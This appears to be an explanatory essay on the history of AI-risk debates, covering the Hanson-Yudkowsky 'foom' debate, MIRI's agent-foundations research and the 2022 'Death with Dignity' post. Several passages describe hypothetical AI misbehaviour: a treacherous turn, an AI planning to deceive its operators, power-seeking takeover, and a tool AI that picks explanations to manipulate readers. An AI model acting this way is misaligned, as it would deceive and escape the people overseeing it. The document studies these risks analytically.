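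Yudkowsky became more specific during the debate. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", he predicted that an AI would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. It would then quickly deliver technologies that would take humans decades to develop, probably including advanced nanotechnology. Near the end of the debate, he listed his positions in "What I Think, If Not Why" (2008) and said his argument would still work if the jump took two years. He considered even the range from a week to a century narrow for a machine, because it spans only about 10^15 to 10^19 consecutive steps on the processors of the time.

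Yudkowsky expected the jump to go badly by default. He thought researchers with shallow insights would build an AI that modified itself haphazardly, and its values would drift. Once it was smart enough to improve itself without changing its goals, it would keep whatever values it then had forever. Hanson pointed out that if a two-year jump became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of."

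### Hanson's case for gradual, shared progress

MIRI later published the debate as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and then suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

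The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computer tools could help people make better computer tools. At a famous demonstration in 1968, his team showed the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without dominating anything. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

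Hanson listed conditions that determine how far one competitor can pull ahead. A lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning makes it easier to win again, and smaller when competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. Farming and industry had spread their benefits more widely than some earlier breakthroughs. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and he took it as a good sign for the future.

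Hanson expected rapid change. In 1998 he had forecast that AI could cut the time the world economy takes to double to between a month and a year, and he expected that people would learn to run copies of human brains on computers. He thought many people and firms would take part in the growth. He also believed much of intelligence consists of knowledge, and he admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long project to enter everyday facts into a computer by hand.

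Yudkowsky saw intelligence as the ability to learn. He thought it came mostly from "architecture", a mind's basic design, and that designing a good one depended on deep insights. In his view, a well-designed mind would need less data and computing power than a human does. A few programmers could teach it at first, and it could later draw on a large supply of electronic data.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because better tools did not give the team better brains, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence. A reader objected that self-improvement often stops early, since a program that learns to speed up one kind of calculation can speed up its own code once and then have nothing left to gain. Yudkowsky said he had already made the same point. He and Hanson disagreed about whether an AI would find enough further gains to keep improving, and whether it could do so without help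 from the rest of the economy.

### What a small difference in returns can do

A simple equation shows why this matters so much. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for AI. Let I be an AI's intelligence, starting at 1, and let t be time in arbitrary units. Suppose that the AI improves at a rate that depends on how intelligent it already is:

dI/dt = I^k

The exponent k describes how much extra intelligence speeds up further improvement.

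- If k is below 1, growth follows a power law, I = (1 + (1 − k)t)^(1/(1 − k)). With k = 0.5, this is (1 + t/2)².
- If k = 1, growth is exponential, I = e^t.
- If k = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
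| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no solution |

A real machine would reach a physical limit before its intelligence became infinite, and the equation would stop applying. At t = 0.5, the three curves are still close together, so early progress would be a poor guide to which one an AI was on. Small changes in k also make a large difference. By t = 10, intelligence reaches 1,024 with k = 0.9 and about 22,000 with k = 1, while with k = 1.1 it becomes infinite. The equation also leaves out chip supplies, slow experiments and competitors, which were central to Hanson's case.

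Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the size of these returns as an open problem. He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear chain reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if the average is below one. Yudkowsky called this average k, but it is different from the exponent k in the equation above. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

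He then described three possible futures. In the "intelligence fizzle", each improvement takes exponentially more work than the last, so progress slows to a stop. In the "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth, but no single AI matters much compared with an economy of billions of people. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI quickly turns its gains into better software and more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

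As evidence for an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky argued that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that greater intelligence did not become exponentially harder to evolve. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is at best indirect evidence about AI development, since developers improve software by very different means.

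### Who was right about data and computing power

Hanson has been closer to right about data and computing power. Large language models improved fairly steadily as companies trained them on more text with more chips. Many researchers contributed small improvements, which competitors copied. Yudkowsky had expected deep insights to matter more and resources to matter less. Garfinkel (2022) counted this forecast against him in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

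Hanson was wrong about how machines would get their knowledge. Language models learned it from text using a general method, while hand-built systems like Cyc fell far behind. Nobody has yet run a copy of a human brain on a computer. Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence is about learning has held up well. In 2017 he argued that AlphaGo Zero's success supported his view, because its design was fairly simple. Hanson thought one board game was weak evidence about general intelligence.

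By 2026 the leading AI companies were using AI to write most of their code and do a growing share of their research. This is an early form of the feedback Yudkowsky described, and it weakens Hanson's comparison with Engelbart. A company that can run thousands of AI researchers has something like a large community of tool builders of its own, and may need fewer insights from outside.

Still, progress so far has taken years and enormous amounts of hardware, and no company has left all its competitors behind. AI-assisted research shows that AI can contribute to its own improvement, but not that the returns are large enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The record to 2026 does not rule one out, because the early part of an explosion could look much like ordinary fast growth. A slower rise would give people more time to respond, but it would not make human values any easier to specify.

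### Carlsmith's diagnosis of "deep atheism"

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) tries to identify the attitude behind these arguments and describes Yudkowsky as a "deep atheist". An ordinary atheist may still trust nature, tradition or human reason to lead somewhere good, but a deep atheist mistrusts all of these, as well as intelligence in general. If no benevolent creator made the world, things have no built-in tendency to be good, and smart minds have no such tendency either if intelligence only helps them get what they already want.

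This helps explain what changed in 2002. Yudkowsky had already rejected his parents' Orthodox Judaism, but until then he still trusted intelligence, which in Carlsmith's terms was another god.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky mentioned biologists who had expected animals to limit their own breeding for the good of the group. He wrote that when an experimenter selected for small populations, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Carlsmith says he does not see this result in the paper Yudkowsky cited. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky most powerful when he writes about death, as when he insisted, after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, that nothing in the universe had been looking after Yehuda.

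Carlsmith shares many of these views and says Yudkowsky was central to getting him worried about AI. But he points out that someone who follows the evidence honestly may find that some people, institutions or natural processes deserve trust. How pessimistic someone should be before seeing the evidence also depends on what they value. Someone who wants a flourishing civilization should expect a random arrangement of matter to disappoint them, while someone who only wants to avoid suffering might be content with it.

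In his next essay, Carlsmith argued that people who trust nothing else with the future can easily come to want control of it themselves. Yudkowsky wants human values to shape the galaxies, so his objection to an AI that seeks power has to be that it has the wrong goals. Carlsmith worries that this reasoning leaves out what people have learned from dictators, that unchecked power is dangerous whatever the goals of those who seek it. Hanson's "act of war" objection had come from a similar concern.

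Carlsmith thinks the risk of AI systems seeking power is disturbingly substantial. But he calls the claim that they would strongly converge on dangerous kinds of power-seeking "one of the weaker bits of the AI risk story", and sees the chance that it is false as a key source of hope. An AI that got little extra benefit from more resources, or that cared only about the next few days, would have much less to gain from taking over the world.

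## The turn to mathematical foundations, 2010–2020

Yudkowsky's essays argued that a superintelligence would need almost exactly the right goals, but they did not explain how to give it any goals at all. By 2010 the Singularity Institute was ten years old and had neither built an AI nor worked out how to make one safe. It spent much of its time on conferences, essays and teaching people to reason better. Critics who shared its worry about human extinction began to ask whether it was helping, and in 2013 it dropped most of its other work to do mathematics.

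### Critics who shared the worry

In August 2010 Jonah S., a graduate student in mathematics, argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that the institute was putting people off the subject of existential risk. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would have the job of "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up." Most of the able people Jonah knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and Jonah thought they now took extinction less seriously. He advised donors to withhold money until the staff spoke more carefully.

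Some LessWrong users agreed, and two of them checked the forum against published lists of cult traits and reached opposite conclusions. Another replied that people cannot choose how confident they are, so sounding less certain would be lying. One doubter estimated the risk. He gave a 30% chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen self-improving AIs would take off abruptly, a 10% chance that it would lack adequate safeguards, and a 10% chance that it would then go rogue. That comes to 0.3%, which he called completely unacceptable. In 2010 someone could support the institute's cause while thinking disaster very unlikely. In 2014 Jonah added a note saying he had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the institute and that his criticisms no longer applied.

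In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a much longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He was more pessimistic about Friendly AI than the people trying to build it. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had designed an AI, written what it believed was an airtight argument that the AI was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone then switched the AI on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes.

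Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car, whereas an "agent" carries out the plan it has chosen. Almost all software could run as a tool, so he expected that very advanced AI could too, and that people could use it to study safety before building any agent. Third, he thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

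He also doubted that the institute was competent. It had few objectively impressive achievements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, agreed with many of the complaints, especially those about past competence.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that a superhuman tool would be much harder to make safe than it sounds. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could check the claim by reading the sequence. If its designers required explanations that people accept, the tool would be selecting explanations for their effect on the reader. He borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no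 cost.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that much software already acts without human approval, including programs that trade shares in microseconds. The later development of large language models partly supported both sides. The models began much like Karnofsky's tools, producing text for a person to read, but developers soon connected them to other programs and let them act. Karnofsky had foreseen that people might build agents to gain power quickly. He thought such people would ignore safety theory anyway, so he saw stopping them as the remedy.

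The most important part of Yudkowsky's reply for the institute's future was his argument that someone had to be able to read the equations for a proposed AI and see what it would actually do. He thought both tools and agents would require such specialists, and he wanted to train them.

### Why the institute chose mathematics

In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." It had just sold its annual conference to Singularity University, an unrelated organization, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

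MIRI had several practical reasons for choosing mathematics. Oxford and Cambridge had begun public outreach with a prestige that MIRI could not match (MIRI, 2013). Good philosophical work on AI was hard to buy, but a mathematician could take up a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs. When MIRI posted a draft result from a week-long November 2012 workshop on its blog, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. The workshop had four participants, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined.

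Yudkowsky had a deeper reason, which he defended in October 2013 against Karnofsky and two young scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic). In MIRI's edited transcript (2014), Steinhardt argued that statistical methods could make an AI reliable. Yudkowsky trusted statistics only for situations like those already tested. If someone draws 1,000 good items from a well-mixed barrel, the next one will probably be good too, but he thought an AI that had become superintelligent would no longer be in a situation like the ones it was tested in.

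Yudkowsky also worried about self-modification, because any rewrite could permanently change an AI's goals. If each rewrite independently had a 1% chance of corrupting them, the goals would survive 100 rewrites with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and 1,000 rewrites with a probability of about 1 in 23,000. He did not think the AI would notice the damage. When an AI has a false belief, he said, "reality bites back" because its predictions fail, but nothing it observes would show that its goals were wrong.

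Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because it is really pursuing smiles, and that eventually fills the universe with smiley faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible because they thought an AI with such a brittle grasp of happiness would break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fully understand the difference between happiness and smiles, and that its programmers would have misunderstood the AI.

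Steinhardt expected companies to work on teaching AI complicated goals, since they would want it to do complicated things. When he admitted he knew of nobody working on the general problem, Yudkowsky said he expected that to remain true in 30 years. But less than four years later, in 2017, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two video clips looked better. Companies later trained chatbots in a similar way. Yudkowsky could still say that this teaches an AI to do what people approve of, which is close to the failure he had described.

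### The 2014 research agenda

MIRI set out its program in a paper by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* and later *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI looked for problems that nobody could solve even in a much easier version of the task. For example, the researchers might assume unlimited computing power and a very simple goal, then look for what still went wrong. They had a precedent in Claude Shannon, who worked out in 1950 how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess. No real machine could run that procedure, but it showed what a practical program had to approximate.

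The largest part of the agenda covered four subjects:

- **Realistic world-models.** The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had described an ideal agent called AIXI, which learns about its surroundings but treats itself as separate from them. Yudkowsky noted that it might drop an anvil on its own head, since nothing in its model of the world represents the computer it runs on.
- **Decision theory.** An agent may have to deal with copies of itself, or with others who can predict what it will do, and standard theories handle these cases badly.
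- **Logical uncertainty.** Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real one has to guess at mathematical facts it has not had time to work out.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent may need to trust a successor that is smarter than it is, and whose choices it therefore cannot predict. MIRI named this problem after Vernor Vinge.

### An agent that cannot trust its successor

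The last problem is the clearest example of what MIRI was doing. Let T be a formal theory of arithmetic with fixed rules for checking proofs, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ." Kurt Gödel showed how to express claims of this form as statements about numbers, so T can prove things about its own proofs.

Suppose that agent A takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It is thinking of building agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule. A can read B's code, so it can prove

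B takes action x → □(x is safe)

Before it builds B, it wants to prove

B takes action x → x is safe

To get from the first statement to the second, A needs to know that whatever T proves safe really is safe, or □(x is safe) → (x is safe). This looks harmless, since A already relies on T for its own actions. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

A can therefore fill the gap for a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. A would have to find a safety proof for everything B might do, and then it would have little reason to build B.

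Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Make a new theory, U, by adding "φ is false" to T.
2. In U, φ is false, so □φ must be false as well. U therefore proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to it cannot produce a contradiction. This step is simple enough to formalize in U, so U proves that U is consistent.
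4. By Gödel's result, U must be inconsistent.
5. Adding "φ is false" to T therefore does produce a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

One way around the obstacle is to give A a stronger theory than B. Let T₁ be T plus every statement of the form □φ → φ. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can only approve a successor of its own that uses a still weaker theory. If the first agent starts with a hundred layers, it can approve a line of a hundred descendants, but each is worse at proving things than its parent, whereas an AI that improves itself thousands of times should be getting better at reasoning.

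MIRI did not expect a real AI to run on formal arithmetic. Yudkowsky said in the 2013 discussion that this sort of logic fits the outside world badly, and that an AI would reason about the world with probabilities. He wanted proof-like reliability only at the core, where the AI decides how to change itself. MIRI worried that if nobody could describe even an idealized agent that had good reason to trust its successor, nobody understood self-improvement well enough to rely on it in a real machine.

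However, engineers do not prove that their next computer will be safe, and people trust their own future judgment without proof. The obstacle matters in practice only if an AI needs near-perfect reliability through a long series of rewrites, and Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had disagreed about whether it does.

### What logical induction solved

MIRI's best-known result came in September 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published "Logical Induction." They described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. For example, it would learn to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7, until it could calculate the digit.

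The researchers treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. They required that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Any lasting pattern of mistakes in the prices would let some trader do this, so such patterns must disappear over time.

An algorithm that meets this requirement also learns to trust the probabilities it will assign later. Assuming it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement roughly 90% or more now. It doesn't have to prove that its future reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem does not prevent this trust. Soares counted the paper as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the agenda's open problems.

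"Logical Induction" solved only part of the successor problem. Its algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no stated limit on how long that takes. The algorithm also produces beliefs rather than actions, and it learns to trust its own later beliefs, which is easier than trusting a different machine to act safely.

### Respectability and gloom

While MIRI worked on these problems, the subject became respectable. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, presented many of Yudkowsky's concerns in a measured style in *Superintelligence* (2014). He warned of a "treacherous turn," in which an AI might behave well while weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win. He described catastrophe as a plausible default outcome and spent much of the book on ways to avoid it. Bill Gates recommended the book, and Elon Musk wrote after reading it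 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI left most public outreach to groups at Oxford, Cambridge, MIT and Berkeley.

MIRI had little interest in asking governments to intervene. In 2000 Yudkowsky had planned to evade laws that delayed AI. In the 2016 interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him what he would do as "King of the World." Yudkowsky answered that he might gather researchers on an island to work on AI in secret, with pay as good as a hedge fund's. But without magical powers or an "utterly unshakeable regime", he did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long in a world full of computers.

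He had not yet lost hope. He told Horgan that outcomes "can be made good" through hard work, and listed three ways MIRI's work could prove unnecessary. There might be no intelligence explosion, sufficiently advanced AI might automatically be nice, or the methods engineers develop to control weaker AI might also work on superhuman AI. He thought all three were improbable. The third became the main point of dispute once companies could try such methods on language models.

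His essays of 2017 were gloomier. In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", he described a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students filled in questionnaires while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups did not report it. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works because it lets everyone know that leaving is socially acceptable. He expected no comparable signal for AI, and thought that experts would still be calling it distant shortly before it arrived. This was too pessimistic about the public, as MIRI (2024) later reported that policymakers and the public had taken the risk more seriously after ChatGPT than it had expected.

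Two further essays compared AI safety with computer security. An ordinarily careful programmer worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, and encrypts it. A programmer with what Yudkowsky called "security mindset" avoids storing the passwords at all, so that safety depends on fewer assumptions. He thought that few people could work like this and that AI projects would not listen to them. He also argued that a project far below the required standard gains almost nothing from modest improvements. Doubling odds of 1 to 1,000 raises the chance of success from about 0.1% to 0.2%, while doubling even odds raises it from 50% to 67%.

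### Whether the mathematics fit machine learning

By then neural networks dominated AI, and critics doubted that agent foundations had much to do with them. Rice and Manheim (2022) called the core of the program one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Karnofsky, the program's most important critic, had gone on to lead its most important funder, Open Philanthropy. This large grantmaker had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

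In 2017 the head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work put the chance that MIRI's mathematical research would be very helpful at about 10%. He knew of no one who had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to fix a problem in a real AI system. Few AI researchers had become strong supporters of the work, although some liked MIRI's other ideas. He also thought training AI to reason in ways people approve of was more promising. Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its funding for MIRI that year, partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised the logical induction paper.

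MIRI replied that critics were judging the work as if it were an attempt to design a system. Soares called its aim "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not say clearly what happens when someone adds 8 to infinity or subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation. A student can today, because later mathematicians found better concepts. Yudkowsky made the same point with an imaginary world in which people want to fly to the Moon but have no theory of gravity. Working out how a cannonball could circle the Earth would not give them a rocket, but they would need to understand it to aim one.

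This is a reasonable defense of basic research, but it makes failure hard to recognize, since researchers can always say that they are less confused than before. It also leaves open whether they were clarifying the concepts that mattered. Agent foundations contributed little to how companies built or trained large language models, which supports the critics. How to trust a successor did become a practical question once AI systems were helping to develop newer ones, but developers approached it through testing and monitoring rather than proofs.

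### Secrecy and disappointment

MIRI began a second, more engineering-heavy line of research in 2017. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it decided to publish them. He feared that a real insight into how minds work would also help others build dangerous AI, and he wanted researchers to think without worrying about what was safe to share. Under this policy, outsiders could not judge most of the new work or correct its mistakes. Karnofsky had already complained in 2012 that the institute had too few ways of finding out when it was wrong.

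In December 2020, Soares wrote that the effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. This judgment did not cover agent foundations research, which continued on a small scale but had not produced a way to align a real system either. MIRI was now looking for plans that "may yet have a shot at working."

Yudkowsky had long believed that laws could delay AI only briefly, so he had put most of his hope in a technical solution. When that hope faded he had no other plan, and in 2021 and 2022 he said publicly that he saw no way out. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update thought he had inferred too much from one group's failure. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared basic assumptions, as physicists did when they spent decades looking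 for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it.

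## The "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022

In an online chat with invited guests in early September 2021, Yudkowsky first explained at length why he saw no way to avert an AI catastrophe. MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript on November 11. The only named guest was Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist who made an early version of the instrumental convergence argument.

One guest asked what Yudkowsky would have safety researchers work on if he could assign them all, and he answered, "I don't know." He called the situation "incredibly grim" and did not think hard work alone would be enough. He said people could only prepare for a "miracle", meaning that some part of his picture of AI would turn out to be wrong in a helpful way. He described this preparation as "trying to die with more dignity."

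Another guest asked whether the main difficulty was technical or social, and he said it was technical. He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and someone else to build it about a year later. Even if both held back, he expected AGI to reach Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies within another couple of years, and one of them would run a system powerful enough to kill everyone. A careful project would therefore have about two years to build an AI that was both safe and able to stop all the others, which he thought was too hard to do in that time.

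The guest objected that this sounded like a failure to coordinate, since humanity could agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he was considering only plausible levels of cooperation. When someone suggested making the public afraid of AI research, he asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He also worried that officials would respond to public fear by trying to build AGI before other countries did.

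A third proposal was to use AI only for narrow tasks, with people approving each action only after they understood why it was good. Yudkowsky thought an AI that limited could draw cats but not save the world. An AI able to save the world, perhaps by designing molecular machines, would produce designs that no human could check. The guest suggested working up to such designs slowly, with people checking each step. Yudkowsky expected someone to end the world with stolen code decades before that worked. His argument assumed that only a very powerful AI could stop reckless developers. If governments could stop them, a weaker and safer AI might be enough.

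### What the post claimed

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard.

His main example was the work of Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic who studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought that, at best, this work would let someone at DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the company would carry on because competitors were close behind and there was no proof of danger. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he thought, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

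Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%." He suggested that people instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. In his view, it would be more dignified to die after someone had given the managers of AI projects a good warning than after no one had tried to produce one. Yudkowsky mostly asserted in the post that the situation was hopeless, and he published the detailed argument, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", that June.

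### How dignity adds up

Yudkowsky defined dignity as an increase in humanity's log-odds of survival. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and a project earns

dignity in bits = log₂(odds after) − log₂(odds before)

Each doubling of the odds therefore earns one bit, wherever it starts.

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
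| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns the same dignity as raising it from 33.3% to 50%. But with eight billion people alive, the first saves about 8 million lives in expectation and the second about 1.3 billion.

The scale is useful because bits add up. Ten projects worth one bit each would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to just over 50%. Any five of them alone would raise it only to about 3%, so the first five matter as much as the last five, even though they add far fewer percentage points.

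One reader disagreed with most of the post's factual claims but liked the scale, and offered a model in which it makes sense. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its safety research exceeds some unknown threshold T. If that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean m and spread s, then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(m − T)/s))

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (m − T)/s

Raising m by one unit adds 1/s to the log-odds, whatever T is. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree about T can therefore agree about how much a project helps. A breakthrough might cut the optimist's p(doom) from 20% to 10% and the pessimist's from 99% to 98%. Both changes roughly double the odds of survival, though they differ greatly in percentage points. Nobody knows whether the real chances follow this curve.

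### Whether it follows from valuing survival

Maximizing dignity and maximizing the probability of survival lead to the same choice between two known chances of survival, because the higher probability always has the higher log-odds. They can lead to different choices when one option is a gamble. Another reader compared a fixed 0.5% chance of survival with a coin flip between 0.1% and 1%. The coin flip gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so someone who only wanted humanity to survive would choose it. But its log-odds average about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the fixed 0.5%, so someone maximizing average dignity would choose the fixed 0.5%.

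Such a person might also avoid learning the truth, even though the post urged people to face reality. If the coin has landed but nobody has looked, the chance is still 0.55%, or about −7.5 bits. Looking lowers the expected score to −8.3 bits without changing anyone's prospects.

A reply in the same discussion compared the rule to careful betting. A gambler who expects many more bets should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because they would have a 49% chance of going bankrupt. Similarly, people far from success can look for gains that build on one another, as long as they remember that the probability of survival is what counts in the end. This makes dignity a short-run rule of thumb, which does not always follow from valuing survival.

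Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed to have around a 50% chance, where the same gain in log odds raises the probability most. He said he had partly burned himself out and was now trying a little less hard.

The rule was mainly meant to motivate people. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain can expect to fail at preventing it, but can still succeed at improving the odds. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted that goal for the sake of argument but found the language of dying demotivating. Yudkowsky did not want anyone to accept death calmly or stop regretting it.

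### Against false hope and desperate schemes

Yudkowsky wrote much of the post as answers to imagined questions. One questioner had a clever plan that would almost certainly fail, and asked whether to act as if it would work, since everyone would die otherwise. Yudkowsky said no, because people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If they make three independent ones, each with a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being real. He expected any survivors to be people who had kept looking at their actual situation and were ready when something unexpectedly went right.

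He also discounted plans heavily. If a plan seemed certain to work in theory, even to him, he gave it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. If a plan seemed to have a 40% chance in an untested field like this one, he gave it none. He defended this by pointing to rocketry and computer security, where surprises usually make things worse. But he did not derive those numbers, and applying them makes nearly every proposal look hopeless.

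Other questioners asked whether they should lie about how much hope there was, or break other moral rules to save the world. Yudkowsky replied that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure". He argued that if good people lied, nobody could trust them when they needed to cooperate. He compared such schemes to robbing a bank to help the poor, which looks good only to someone who overlooks most of the consequences.

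A reader objected that people should break moral rules if doing so really improved the odds of survival, even slightly. Another replied that people often misjudge such small effects so badly that they make things worse. That is a better argument for restraint than hopelessness is, because it also applies to people who think their scheme might work. Yudkowsky used both arguments. He admitted that some of his self-described fans might not be safe to be around in a crisis, and said he had failed to teach them what he knew.

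### What was a joke

The last questioner pointed out the date and asked whether the post was an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answered, then called it a preview of what he might have to say if things became that desperate. He had just explained that he wanted to give people who might panic an easy way to avoid believing him.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed that only the post's title and last answer were jokes. Yudkowsky was already that pessimistic, found the idea of dignity motivating, and was sincerely recommending it to others who shared his pessimism. The "0%" was a loose way of speaking, as in many of his other posts.

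Bensinger also separated Yudkowsky's views from MIRI's policy. Much of MIRI's research leadership thought humanity's chances were very low, and the organization made decisions accordingly. But it had not given up, and it did not require its staff to be pessimistic or to think in terms of dignity. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers may not represent the whole staff, but they show that even at MIRI, not everyone was nearly certain of failure.

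The joke still caused confusion. Speyer, whose speech *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes the post at length, did not know how seriously to take it. Speyer also pointed out that even if a person's best model of AI might give humanity almost no chance of survival, their overall estimate of that chance should be higher because the model could be wrong. Garfinkel did take the post seriously, and wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* partly because he thought its near-certainty was mistaken and would do harm if it spread.

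### How Yudkowsky's estimate rose

Yudkowsky gave few figures before 2022. After his 2023 media appearances, TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* reported his p(doom) as 99%.

| When | What he said |
|---|---|
| Probably the early 2010s, as he recalled in 2022 | Survival seemed to have around a 50% chance |
| 2016 | Hard work could still bring a good outcome (no figure) |
| September 2021 | The situation was "incredibly grim" (no figure) |
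| April 2022 | The chance of survival was about 0%, after rounding |
| 2023 | p(doom) was 99% |

He gave the 50% figure from memory and did not say which years he meant. Soares's estimates moved in both directions. According to Bensinger, a newspaper reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming good enough safeguards. Soares later raised his estimate to at least 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico where people from across the field seemed willing to cooperate. He lowered it again when the politics got worse and he decided that some of those people understood the problem less well than he had thought.

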